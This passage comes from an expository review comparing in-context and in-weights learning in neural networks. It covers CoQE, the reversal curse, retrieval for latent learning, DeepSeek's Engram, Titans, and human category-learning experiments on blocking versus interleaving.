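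Temporary forgetting did work after the researchers added heads that copy a token's embedding straight from the input to the output. It then failed only when the training problems had used the smallest set of symbols, 150. The results may differ from Anand and colleagues' because Lazić and colleagues' test tokens stayed in the vocabulary after the resets ended, which gave the network plenty of time to learn never to produce them. Whatever the reason, temporary forgetting isn't always enough for tasks that depend on unfamiliar symbols.

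### Two encoders instead of one

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, proposed changing the network itself. They examined the final activations for the character to be labelled in transformers trained on the Omniglot task. In networks that memorised well, the activations for drawings of the same character clustered clearly, but changing the character's label in the context hardly moved them. In networks that used context well, changing the label did move the activations, but different characters were harder to separate. The researchers inferred that information about the character and information about the context were competing for the same activations.

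Their network, CoQE, encodes the two separately. One encoder, φ, processes the item in the question without seeing the context. The other, ω, processes the context without seeing the question. The network multiplies their outputs number by number and adds up the results:

answer = ω(context) · φ(question)

If φ turns the question into (2, 1) and ω turns the context into (3, −1), the answer is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A context that gives (0, 4) changes the answer to 4 without changing how the network represents the question. In mathematics, the dual of the space that lists like φ belong to is the set of linear rules that turn those lists into single numbers, which explains the paper's title.

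To label characters, CoQE needs one such rule for every label, and it stores these permanent rules in its weights. When a label appears in the context, the context encoder computes a temporary rule that replaces the label's permanent one for that sequence. Training reduces the sum of two errors, one with the replacements and one without. It also adds random noise to the scores that include the replacements, and increases the noise over time.

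The researchers trained each network for 100,000 steps under five combinations of burstiness and skew. The average scores were:

| Network | Parameters | In-context test | In-weights test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.9 million | 64.4% | 47.3% |
| With L2 regularisation | 0.9 million | 63.2% | 53.2% |
| With temporary forgetting | 0.9 million | 50.5% | 39.7% |
| Larger transformer | 2.0 million | 50.3% | 88.5% |
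| CoQE | 1.0 million | 88.7% | 79.2% |
| Larger CoQE | 2.0 million | 90.7% | 86.7% |

Chance on the in-context test is 50%, so only CoQE did well on both tests. When the training data were very repetitive (α = 2), however, the larger CoQE scored 68% on the in-weights test, while the transformer of the same size scored 99%.

The comparison with the other remedies isn't very informative. The researchers acknowledge that L2 regularisation may need around 10 million steps to take effect, and that the forgetting method they used was designed for random embeddings, which their tests didn't include.

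It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the separate encoders. Without the noise, CoQE scored 55% on the in-context test and nearly 100% on the in-weights test, so separate encoders alone didn't stop the network from relying on stored knowledge. Adding noise to an ordinary transformer didn't help either, which suggests that CoQE needs both. The paper proves that the softmax generally prevents a standard attention layer from being split into an ω and a φ of fixed length, and attributes the conflict between the two strategies to this. But removing the softmax wasn't enough to remove the conflict, since a transformer without it averaged only 50.5% on the in-context test and 49.8% on the in-weights test.

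CoQE also did better than transformers when the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings from Llama language models. The transformers stayed at chance on the in-context test, while CoQE scored 80% with embeddings from the 1-billion-parameter model, 75% with the 3-billion model's and 65% with the 8-billion model's. Its in-weights scores were all above 93%.

In a final experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-2 on arithmetic word problems and tested it on invented sums such as "L + Y = E". CoQE's method was much more accurate on the invented sums than the alternatives. However, the context of the ordinary problems also contained their answers, so the paper's "in-weights" score for this task doesn't show that the model had memorised anything. The method also needs a clear division between context and question, and its theory covers only single-value answers, which leaves out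 most of what people use language models for.

### Attempts with larger language models

In *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024) applied active forgetting to text-generating models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. After further training to add new languages, these models did better than conventionally trained ones on six of seven multilingual benchmarks. This shows that models of that size can tolerate repeated resets, but the benchmarks measured transfer between languages, not the use of context with unfamiliar tokens.

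In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) finetuned four models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters without changing their architecture. They wanted each model to perform a task well by itself and also to use a relevant example if a user supplied one. They therefore gave each training question up to five solved examples and varied how similar these were to the question.

Models finetuned with randomly chosen examples in context learned the task but gradually lost the ability to use context. Even when the context contained a very similar example, they did worse than models finetuned without any examples. Models finetuned with the most similar examples available kept using context but learned less in their weights, and they were more likely to copy an answer that didn't fit the question. Both results would follow if using context and learning in the weights compete to reduce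 the same error. Random examples rarely reduce the error, so using them brings little benefit, while very similar examples leave little error for the weights to learn from.

The solution was to mix random and similar examples in training. Some questions came with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones, so the model had to find the relevant one. The researchers also added paraphrases of some questions along with their answers. Models trained this way did well, or at least competitively, at every level of similarity when translating into four languages, writing database queries and converting sentences into formal commands.

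Malu and colleagues measured in-weights learning by how similar a model's answers were with random examples and with none. Similar answers show that the model isn't relying on the context, but it could be giving the same bad translation both times. The accuracy results make that less of a worry. These findings are the best evidence that in-context and in-weights learning can coexist in a language model of useful size, though the researchers tested one task at a time and never used random embeddings.

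### Is this flexible use of both?

Using memory for common words and context for rare ones is a sensible way to reduce the average error, in line with the theory of choosing the more accurate source. But this flexibility is limited, because the choice of strategy depends largely on a word's history in training and not on which strategy the current sentence requires. A network that relies on memory for common words will still treat "happy" as an adjective in "The happy is dog". Raising N makes context more influential, but for common words in general, and the researcher has to choose N before training.

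The networks were somewhat more flexible with ambiguous words. Their overall accuracy was nearly perfect, which memory alone couldn't achieve, so they must have used context for words that could be either nouns or adjectives, including common ones. They had learned which words needed context as well as which words were rare. But the strategy still depended on the word, so this wouldn't help with a word whose role had never varied in training.

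In CoQE, the designers decided when context should replace memory. Whenever a label appears in the context, the context overrides that label's permanent rule. CoQE's in-context test also counted only the labels 0 and 1 as possible answers, so the character's trained label could not be chosen. Malu and colleagues' models come closer to using both strategies flexibly, because they responded to how relevant the examples were to the question. But a relevant example normally supported the translation that a well-trained model would have produced without it.

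A fully flexible network would use both strategies for the same item. For example, it would answer 7 when asked about ◊ alone, 4 when a message redefines ◊, and 7 again when the message is gone.

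## Is stored knowledge less flexible, and does a separate memory help?

A network that always chose correctly between 7 and 4 as the meaning of ◊ might still fail when asked which symbol means 7. Training on "◊ means 7" improves the prediction of 7 after ◊, but does not directly improve the prediction of ◊ after "the symbol for 7 is". The network may therefore be able to draw fewer inferences from a sentence stored in its weights than from the same sentence in its context.

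### From A to B, but not back

Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse. They finetuned language models on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Such training raises

P("the director of *A Journey Through Time*" | "Daphne Barrington is")

but a question about who directed the film depends on

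P("Daphne Barrington" | "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is")

which doesn't appear in the training error. If the sentence is in the context, attention can draw on both halves of it, whichever the question mentions.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared finetuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts with putting each whole set in its context. For the largest sets, however, they put only about an eighth of the documents in context, because the documents overlapped and the model did worse with very long contexts. They then checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

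| Material | Training set | Context compared with finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | 3,600 examples | Nearly perfect, against nearly zero |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | 100 facts, ten examples each | Somewhat better |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 examples | Much better |
| Invented taxonomy | 2,200 documents | Better on reversals and syllogisms, hardly better on categories with one known fact |

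The score of nearly zero exaggerates the failure to learn the reversal, because a model that had learned nothing would get 25% by choosing among the four names at random. The finetuned model scored lower because it had also learned which names tend to be answers. Some other celebrities had appeared in training in both orders, so their names had already served as answers, and the model always preferred those names.

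Context had a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", perhaps because nonsense words make a long context harder to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's accuracy from context fell considerably.

The taxonomy kept the structure of real categories but renamed everything, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Here the finetuned model did better than chance even on reversals. Related facts may have helped. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model link eagles with birds, even if it can't reverse "birds include eagles".

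Finetuning sometimes works better than learning from context. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did better after finetuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an invented grammar. Finetuning worked better for new strings like those in training, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Learning from context also depended more on which tokens the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

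### Writing out the inferences in advance

If models reason better from context, they can use that ability to prepare their own training data. Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set as context and asked what followed from each document. After they added the resulting statements to the finetuning data, the finetuned model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as the model with the whole training set in context, and better on many of the taxonomy tests.

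This shows that weights can store a reversed fact, and that the limitation is in what the model learns from a single wording. The extra statements all follow from the original ones, but including them in training means the model doesn't have to infer them later. The drawback is that someone has to guess in advance which inferences will be useful.

The added statements helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a document has already stated a fact in other words, the model can predict the next version from context, so training on that version changes its weights less. This would be another case in which predicting accurately from context leaves little error to drive slower learning.

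### Rules from weights, examples from context

An earlier experiment complicates the idea that context is simply more flexible. Suppose a learner learns that a red circle and a red square are both called "dax" and a green square is called "fep", and must then name a green circle. If the learner has inferred that only colour matters, it will answer "fep". If it compares the green circle with each example, there is a tie, because the circle has the same colour as the fep and the same shape as one dax.

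In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers an abstract version of this puzzle, with lists of numbers in place of colours and shapes. The networks always followed the rule when they had learned the three combinations in their weights. When the examples were in the context, they split their answers evenly between the two labels, as expected if they were comparing examples. The training that taught them to use context had favoured neither following the rule nor comparing examples.

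Here the weights produced the simpler and more general solution. This is compatible with the reversal problem because the puzzle requires extending a familiar task to a new item, whereas a reversal requires using one particular fact for a task other than the one it was learned in. Gradual training is good at finding the kind of regularity that the puzzle depends on.

How flexibly a network uses its context depends on its size and on what it has learned to do with a context. A transformer trained on sequences that could be solved only by a rule began to apply rules to new examples in its context, instead of just comparing examples. When the puzzle was given to language models using colour and shape words and nonsense labels, a model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion parameters just compared examples.

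### People learn the same ranking

People sometimes find reversals hard too, so models' failures need to be compared with people's performance. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and language models the same facts ranking five historical figures, including Einstein, Elvis Presley and Lincoln, by supposed chess ability. Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Presley", with each pair of names always in the same order. The test then swapped the names and added pairs that weren't neighbours.

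Of the 72 people, 54 learned the statements well enough to be included in the analysis. They averaged 90% on the test when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when he ranked below. Three finetuned models, each with around 70 billion parameters, averaged 79% and 73% respectively. The models remembered every trained statement but performed at chance when the names swapped places. They did better with the training statements in context, but still worse than people.

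Many people had reorganised the facts. In a questionnaire, 37 of the 54 said they had kept the whole ranking in mind during the test. These 37 were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others and took roughly the same time over every kind of question. The others slowed down for reversals and for most pairs that weren't neighbours. One model, Llama 3.1, answered every question correctly when the researchers put the ranking into its context as a single line.

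People may therefore be flexible largely because of what they do while learning. They turn separate statements into a ranking without being told to, which is similar to the remedy of writing inferences in advance. The evidence is partly self-report, and the ranking is short enough to rehearse. Han and McClelland suggest modelling human learning as a system that retrieves old memories and reasons about them, much as a language model can use documents from a separate store.

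### Learning what you don't yet need

Psychologists had studied a related ability in rats. If a rat explored a maze when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, it ignored any food or water it passed. But when the experimenters later put it back hungry or thirsty, it went quickly to the food or water it needed. Edward Tolman and others called this latent learning, which means learning something irrelevant to the present task that may be useful in a later one.

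Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks are poor at this when they have only their weights to rely on. They illustrate the pattern with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle":

| Question | Sentence in the context | Sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

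Their clearest test used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into other symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook, some used one to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left a few symbols out of every message but kept them in the lists. After training, a transformer could recite these lists, and it could encode the missing symbols when the list was in its context. Without the list in context, it scored close to zero on those symbols.

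The researchers then gave a transformer access to past experience by placing a few old training documents in its context during both training and testing. At least one document was relevant, and the others were usually random. The network now did very well on the missing symbols, and on reversals in a separate set of invented facts. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did training an ordinary network on larger batches, so the improvement came from having relevant information in context.

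The network also had to learn how to use the retrieved information. In the main experiments, some training documents contained a fact together with its reversal, or a codebook together with a message. Without such documents in training, the network scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on the missing symbols, even though retrieval still supplied the right document.

A version of the rat experiment with artificial agents gave weaker results. The agents learned to find objects in mazes. Each maze held 20 objects, five of which were never a goal in training. Retrieving earlier visits helped the agents reach those five, but they still failed often. In one variant, the researchers also had to select visits that had started near the agent's current position.

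In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which document was relevant and supplied it, a setup they call an oracle. A practical system has to find the document itself. Retrieval-augmented generation is a common technique in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to a model's context. It can find the right document for simple reversals, because a search for "Aristotle" finds "Plato taught Aristotle" wherever the name appears in the sentence. It would have more trouble if the useful document shared no words or obvious theme with the question.

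In principle, the network could sometimes supply its own context. A question about a codebook names the codebook, so the network could recite the list before encoding the message. This wouldn't work for "Who taught Aristotle?", because the network learned to produce the sentence starting from "Plato", which is the answer and so isn't in the question.

Lampinen and colleagues, including James McClelland, compare retrieval to the hippocampus. They propose that its fast learning not only avoids interference but also lets an animal recall a whole episode and use details that had no purpose at the time. The evidence from animals is mixed. A 1968 study found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, but a 1982 study did find it. The results for networks don't depend on how the hippocampus works, since the "episodes" are saved documents or, in some of the maze experiments, saved activations.

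### A lookup table beside the network

Retrieval gives the network more text to process. DeepSeek has tried a different kind of separate memory, which holds knowledge in a large table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call it Engram, after the neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory.

They start by observing that transformers use computation to recognise familiar phrases. In an example from other researchers, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents the last word as a country, then as part of a royal title, and only in the sixth layer as Diana. A lookup table could provide this information almost immediately.

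At each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed calculation called a hash turns each short phrase into a row number. Because there are far more phrases than rows, some phrases have to share a row, so Engram uses eight different hashes for each phrase length and joins the rows into one list, e. It then computes

k = W_K e, v = W_V e

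α = σ(h·k/√d)

h ← h + αv

Here h is the network's current list of activations, d is its length, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Engram also rescales h and k before comparing them, and applies a small filter to the result. The number α acts as a gate. If h·k/√d is 3, the network adds 95% of the stored information, and if it is −3, only 5%. A phrase always leads to the same rows, but how much of their information the network adds depends on the surrounding text.

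The rows of Engram's table are weights learned through ordinary training, so Engram is a form of in-weights learning. It can use stored knowledge quickly but still learns it slowly.

For the test to be fair, the parameters for the memory table had to come from another part of the model. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, or experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Reducing the number of experts in each block from 72 to 55 freed 5.7 billion parameters for the table. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

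| Benchmark | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The two tests of plain factual recall improved least, although one would expect a memory to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work that the table saves the model. The internal representations in the fifth layer of the model with the table were most like those in about the twelfth layer of the baseline, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The table may also reduce the work that attention does on nearby words. After both models had received the same extra training on long texts, the model with the table scored 97.0% on finding several items hidden in a long context, against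 84.2% for the baseline. It did so even though the researchers used an earlier version of it, whose loss before the extra training matched the baseline's.

The table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table received about 20 to 25% of the parameters that aren't used for a given token. With a much larger share, the models had too few experts and performed worse.

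With its table switched off, the trained model kept only 29 to 44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This is good evidence that the trained model relies on the table for facts and much less for using context. It doesn't show that the table let the model learn many more facts, since the baseline did nearly as well on TriviaQA without one. The model was also never trained without its table, so some of the drop may come from the disruption itself.

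None of these benchmarks tests reversals, and there is no obvious reason why Engram should solve them. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" adjusts the rows for the phrase ending in "Aristotle" only through predictions of what comes next, so it doesn't directly encourage those rows to store what came before.

DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network with 552 billion parameters and a further 196 billion in Engram tables, which also cover phrases of four tokens. The size is practical because the tokens alone determine which rows the model needs, so software can fetch those rows early from cheaper memory. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed a model by at most 2.8%. The new model differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so comparing their overall scores can't show how much Engram contributes.

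Engram's design comes from N-gram models, an old method of predicting a word from the few words before it. Despite its name, it draws little on theories of human memory, so the name doesn't change what the matched comparison shows.

### A memory that learns while it reads

Engram's table stays fixed once training ends. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built a memory that changes with every input. It is a small neural network inside the larger one, and its weights, M, store links between keys and values, as fast weights do. For each token, the memory's error is the squared difference between the value it returns for the key and the correct value:

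ℓ = |M(k) − v|²

The update has two steps:

new S = η × old S − θ × ∂ℓ/∂M

new M = old M + new S

The researchers call the gradient ∂ℓ/∂M "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts badly. The number θ determines how strongly the current surprise changes the memory, and η determines how much of the previous change carries over. The larger network computes θ and η from the input. If η is zero and M is a single matrix, the update is the error-correcting rule that Schlag and colleagues used, with the factor of 2 from the square absorbed into θ. Titans also lets old contents decay to make room for new ones.

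Suppose one token changes a weight by 0.8 and the next two produce no error. If η is 0.5, the weight still moves by another 0.4 and then 0.2. Behrouz and colleagues justify this by analogy with people, who may remember a whole period after a surprising event and not just its first moment. But these extra changes come from the first token's error, so they strengthen the memory of that token and don't by themselves store the ones that follow. A successor, *ATLAS* (2025), instead measures surprise over a window of several tokens, which is closer to remembering an episode.

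The complete system combines this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text and fixed weights that store knowledge about the task. The researchers report that it did better than transformers with the same context window, did about as well as transformers that could attend to the entire context, and could find items in texts of more than 2 million tokens.

An independent test was less favourable. The original paper came without public code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited* (2025) and trained small models. Titans reads text in chunks and relies on its memory to carry information from one chunk to the next. In a test of recommending films, removing the memory reduced the average ranking score from 0.44 to 0.34, but a conventional transformer that read the whole history scored 0.45. In predicting missing words in news articles, Titans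 was 5.5% accurate with its memory and 5.2% without it, while a conventional model was 5.6% accurate. The memory helped, but in these two tests it mostly recovered performance lost by reading in chunks.

Di Nepi and colleagues also froze all of a trained model except its memory, which they then trained on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers may have produced keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were small and they had to guess at several details of the design, so their experiment doesn't rule out better results at a larger scale.

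Behrouz and colleagues describe attention as short-term memory and the new component as long-term memory. This comparison motivated the design, but the update rule is gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which are standard tools for training networks. The measured benefits don't depend on whether human memory works this way. "Long-term" also overstates how long the memory lasts, because *ATLAS* notes that what such a memory learns typically doesn't carry over to a new, independent context once the memory is cleared.

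## Does a network with both learn as people do?

A network can learn both from context and in its weights without a separate memory. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin and colleagues tested ordinary transformers that could learn in both ways, using tasks from two psychology experiments. They wanted to explain why the best order for studying examples depends on whether a simple rule connects them.

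### One category at a time, or all mixed together?

An art student learning to recognise several painters' styles could study one painter at a time, which psychologists call blocking, or study the painters in mixed order, which is called interleaving. According to *What you learn is more than what you see*, an article on study order, most research comparing the two finds that interleaving works better.

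Noh, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal sequencing during category learning*, found that it depends on the categories. Their 132 participants studied 64 lines of different lengths and slopes, each with one of four labels. In the rule-like version, people could put each category into words, such as "short, steep lines". For the other version, the researchers rotated the boundaries between categories by 45°, so that each label depended on a combination of length and slope with no simple description. A test on the same lines gave these average scores, where guessing would give 25%:

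| Categories | Blocked | Interleaved | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-like | 55% | 46% | 0.47 for blocking |
| Rotated | 55% | 61% | 0.33 for interleaving |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of people's scores. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.055 and p = 0.20), but the effect of study order differed significantly between the two kinds of category. A second experiment, with 192 people and more complicated drawings, had a similar result. In the pooled data, blocking had an advantage of about 7 percentage points for rule-like categories, and interleaving had an advantage of about 5 points for rotated categories.

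Noh and colleagues explain this with two learning systems. One tests rules in working memory, which is easier when examples come one category at a time. The other gradually links lines to labels without a rule. They suggest that interleaving helps with rotated categories because it makes people give up sooner on rules that don't work.

### Errors determine what the weights learn

Russin and colleagues propose that one network can produce both patterns, and they base this on three principles:

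1. In-weights learning lasts after the context has gone, but it can't combine familiar parts in new ways. It also does badly with blocked examples, because each block overwrites the one before.
2. In-context learning can combine familiar parts in new ways and can benefit from blocking, but it leaves little behind once the context has gone.
3. When in-context learning succeeds, the network makes few errors, so its weights hardly change. When in-context learning fails, the errors cause large weight changes, and the network shows the strengths and weaknesses of in-weights learning.

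The third principle matters most because it means the network needs no separate mechanism for choosing which process suits a task. In-context learning happens first because it needs no weight changes, and in-weights learning follows to the extent that errors remain.

### Lines and coloured animals

The researchers turned the line experiment into text. Each item, such as "length-6 orientation-3", had two features with eight possible values each, and one of two labels. One feature determined the label in the rule-like version, and both features did in the rotated version. The network had 32 labelled items in its context and had to label one more.

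The other task came from an experiment by Ronald Dekker, Fabian Otto and Christopher Summerfield, in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. If a blue elephant belongs at (3, 5) and a red alligator at (1, 2), then a blue alligator belongs at (3, 2). People studied nine of the 25 combinations, which made up one row and one column of the grid, and then had to place the other 16. Of the people who studied the row and the column in separate blocks, 47 of 58 (81%) could do this, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) of those who saw the nine examples in mixed order. Russin and colleagues added a rotated version, in which changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates.

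A transformer with random initial weights can't learn either task from context, so the researchers used metalearning, which means training a learner on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. They generated 12,000 tasks for each experiment. The relevant features and labels, or the positions of the colours and animals, changed from task to task, so memorising old answers was little help with new ones. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*, Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers, compares this to learning board games, where the first game takes a while to figure out but by the hundredth a player picks up new rules quickly.

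### Each process alone, then both

The researchers first tested the two processes separately. For in-weights learning, they trained new networks on a single task without any metalearning. For in-context learning, they froze the weights of the metalearned networks. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a preprint of the same study, give the scores:

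| Task | Weights only, blocked | Weights only, interleaved | Context only, blocked | Context only, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-like categories | 50% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Rotated categories | 50% | 98% | 71% | 63% |
| Rule-like locations | 45% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Rotated locations | 51% | 100% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The weights-only scores are for studied items, and the context-only scores are for new ones. With in-weights learning alone, blocking hurt learning in every version. The networks learned category A, then forgot it while learning category B, so they retained half the items. They also failed to categorise new combinations of colour and animal in any condition. With in-context learning alone, the networks categorised every new combination correctly if the task was rule-like and the examples came in blocks.

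Finally, the researchers let the metalearned networks use both processes. On rule-like tasks with blocked examples, the networks answered almost perfectly from the start, so their weights changed little and they forgot nothing. On rotated tasks, in-context learning failed, and the errors caused large weight changes. With blocked examples, these changes overwrote earlier ones, and in the end the networks got 62% of the studied categories and 63% of the studied locations right. With interleaved examples, they got 100% on both.

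The networks therefore showed an advantage for blocking on rule-like tasks and for interleaving on rotated ones, as people do, but on different measures. Blocking helped on new items before any weights changed, while interleaving helped on studied items after training. In Noh and colleagues' experiments, people showed both effects on a single test. On new items before training, the networks scored higher with blocking even on the rotated categories. The published article also reports that order affected accuracy on studied items differently in the two versions of the category task, but this could be true even if blocking helped in neither.

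The category task was also simpler for the networks than for people. People learned four categories, each defined by both length and slope, whereas the networks learned two categories using a rule based on a single feature. Noh and colleagues expected blocking to help people because several rules at once would strain working memory, and they suggested that interleaving might be better with only one or two categories or very simple rules. So the networks showed an advantage for blocking in a case where people might not.

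The explanations of the interleaving advantage differ too. The advantage was nearly 40 percentage points in the networks, where it comes from catastrophic interference, and about 5 in people. Russin and colleagues think a weaker form of the same interference may affect people, since the hippocampus probably doesn't prevent all of it. If they are right, people who study rotated categories in blocks should do worst on the categories they studied first. If interleaving instead helps people by discouraging the use of rules, we have no particular reason to expect this.

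### Why do the networks prefer blocks?

The small networks learned better with blocking because they had been trained with it. All 12,000 metalearning tasks were rule-like and blocked. When the researchers used interleaved location tasks for metalearning instead, this advantage disappeared, and the networks learned new rule-like tasks from context whether they were blocked or interleaved.

The networks' preference for simple rules also came from practice. Networks that had metalearned on rotated location tasks could solve new rotated tasks from context, and did so better with blocked examples, but they failed on the supposedly simpler rule-like tasks. A task is rule-like for these networks if it resembles tasks they have already learned to solve. This result supports the principle that errors determine when in-weights learning takes over, because interference occurred in whichever version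 the networks couldn't solve from context. But it doesn't settle why people prefer blocked examples. Russin and colleagues think the limits of human working memory probably contribute, and their networks had no such limits built in.

Researchers can also set the order of the examples in a transformer's context separately from the order of the examples that change its weights. On the rule-like location task, networks generalised well and forgot nothing when the context was blocked and the weight changes were interleaved. With the opposite arrangement, they generalised poorly and forgot earlier examples. Blocking thus helped the networks when they used context and hurt them when they changed their weights. People can't easily get the benefit without the harm, because the examples still in working memory are usually the ones that have just changed the brain's connections.

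The best evidence that a preference for blocks can arise without special training comes from two large language models, which the researchers tested on the location task using context alone:

| Model | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, interleaved | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94% | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 79% | 0% | 1% |

Russin and colleagues speculate that the models learned this preference from ordinary writing, in which related examples tend to follow one another. The evidence for the preference is thin. GPT-3.5 gave only 80 answers in each condition, and its advantage for blocking wasn't significant by itself (p = 0.1). Both models were old when the article came out in August 2025. Russin and colleagues tested newer models, such as Qwen3-32B, in their 2026 study of transitive inference, but didn't examine the effect of blocking.

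### Slower to learn, easier to recall

The third principle also predicts a trade-off between learning a new task from a few examples (flexibility) and recalling the answers when the examples are gone (retention).

A simple calculation shows why. Take a question with two possible answers, and let c be the support that the context gives to the right one and w the support from the weights. The probability of the right answer is

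p = 1/(1 + e^(−(c + w)))

If the error is the negative logarithm of p, one step of gradient descent changes w by

w ← w + η(1 − p)

The closer p is to 1, the less w changes. Suppose the learning rate, η, is 0.5, w starts at 0, and the learner practises the question 20 times:

| | Context visible (c = 4) | Context hidden (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer at first | 0.98 | 0.50 |
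| First change in w | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| w after 20 rounds | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Probability of the right answer later, without context | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The learner with the context almost never makes a mistake during practice but afterwards does little better than chance, while the learner without it starts by guessing and ends up remembering the answer.

Russin and colleagues tested this in their networks by hiding each example in the context from the attention mechanism with a set probability, to mimic a heavier load on working memory. Hiding more examples made the networks generalise worse from a few examples, learn more slowly and make more errors. But networks that had learned with more examples hidden recalled the studied answers better when the researchers removed the context completely. The same pattern appeared on both tasks, and when the researchers added noise to what attention retrieved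 instead of hiding examples. People show a similar trade-off when they learn under a heavier working-memory load.

However, the experiment doesn't show that errors are the only cause in the networks. The retention test hid all the examples, so networks that had trained with most of them hidden had also practised under similar conditions. The version with noise has the same problem, because its retention test used the maximum noise. One could separate the two explanations by giving networks equal practice without context but different numbers of errors.

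The networks in this experiment had also metalearned on interleaved tasks, according to Russin and colleagues' preprint. They were therefore not the networks that had shown the advantage for blocking. The same principles may explain the two results, but the researchers did not demonstrate both results in one set of trained networks.

### What newer human experiments add

If people learn like the networks, they should remember the nine studied locations in the rotated location task better after interleaved study. This is the clearest new prediction, but it was still untested when Russin and colleagues published their article, because Dekker and colleagues had tested only the rule-like version. Two newer experiments are relevant to other parts of the account.

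Little and Nepangue (2025), in *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, gave everyone the same 16 invented words to study and varied only the instructions. The words fell into four categories determined by their last letter, so "spaksvot" was a plant because it ended in "t". Half the participants were told to find a rule and half to memorise the words. The test then changed the last letters. Someone who had found the rule would call "spaksvok" a tool, because tools ended in "k", while someone who had memorised the words would probably call it a plant, because it looks like "spaksvot".

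The researchers scored each group by the answer that fitted its instructions. Across two experiments with 459 people in the analysis, those looking for a rule scored 53% after blocked study and 29% after interleaved study (d = 0.59). Those memorising scored 60% after blocked study and 74% after interleaved study (d = 0.39). The best order can therefore depend on what the learner is trying to do, even when the material is the same. This broadly fits Russin and colleagues' account, if looking for a rule corresponds to in-context learning and memorising to in-weights learning. But each word appeared six times, and interleaving spread those repetitions out, which is known to help memory. The memorisers may have benefited from the spacing rather than from the mixing of categories.

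The results after a delay are harder to reconcile with the account. In the second experiment, people took the test again about 48 hours later. The memorisers' scores had fallen, but the scores of people looking for a rule had not changed significantly. According to the second principle, what a learner works out from context should be easier to lose.

There are several possible reasons. Four letters are easier to remember than 16 words, and taking the test on the first day may have strengthened people's memory of the rule. A person who discovers a rule can also store the rule itself, perhaps after a single insight. The networks could not, because they could keep what they had inferred from the context only by changing their weights, which they did only when they made errors. Calling in-context learning the counterpart of human rule learning leaves out this ability to store the rule.

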